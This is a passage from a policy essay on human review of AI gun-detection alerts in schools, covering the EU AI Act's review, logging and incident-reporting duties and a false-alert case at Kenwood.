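Under the official explanation of the AI Act's two-person rule, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, both people can come from the same organisation and one can be the system's operator. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment, and the same may be true here unless the second person has to check different evidence.

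A law that required only human review would not have helped at Kenwood, where the reviewers used their judgement and were right. For what happens after review, the Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system. It also recommends that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending officers, and to tell the officers that the call started with an AI alert.

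Those rules address what went wrong. The group's proposal to require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation is riskier, because it could delay a principal who has seen a real gun. It would be safer to require their agreement only when someone is relying on the picture that reviewers had already rejected.

### Measuring errors, keeping logs and reporting incidents

Other legal duties can produce evidence about whether review works. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the systems are, build in automatic logging and report serious incidents. Organisations using the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months.

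Logs are the cheapest of these measures. At Kenwood, the recorded times showed that the cancellation came before the principal's report. Logs are less useful for prevention, because usually nobody reads them until something goes wrong. The six-month minimum for keeping them may be too short for a school. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the search. By then, a school that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence, unless someone had already told it to preserve the records.

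A duty to report incidents lets people outside the school learn of failures, but its value depends on which failures must be reported. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Handcuffing a pupil because of a false alert might meet that definition. A false lockdown that frightened 900 pupils but injured nobody might not, and an alert that reviewers cancelled in time almost certainly wouldn't. Yet cancelled alerts are the best early warning, since Baltimore County had thousands of them before the alert that brought armed police.

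A duty to measure errors would use that information, and the Rite Aid case shows that American regulators already treat failing to measure them as a fault. The duty would need a precise definition of an error to be of much use, as the disputed ShotSpotter figures from Pittsburgh and New York show. A useful law would make schools publish the number of alerts, what caused each one and how many the reviewers rejected. It would also require staged tests, because ordinary records cannot show how many real guns reviewers would have dismissed.

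Publishing these figures would also help to assign responsibility. If reviewers approved most staged pictures of umbrellas, a school that kept relying on those reviewers could hardly blame the next false alarm on one employee's carelessness.
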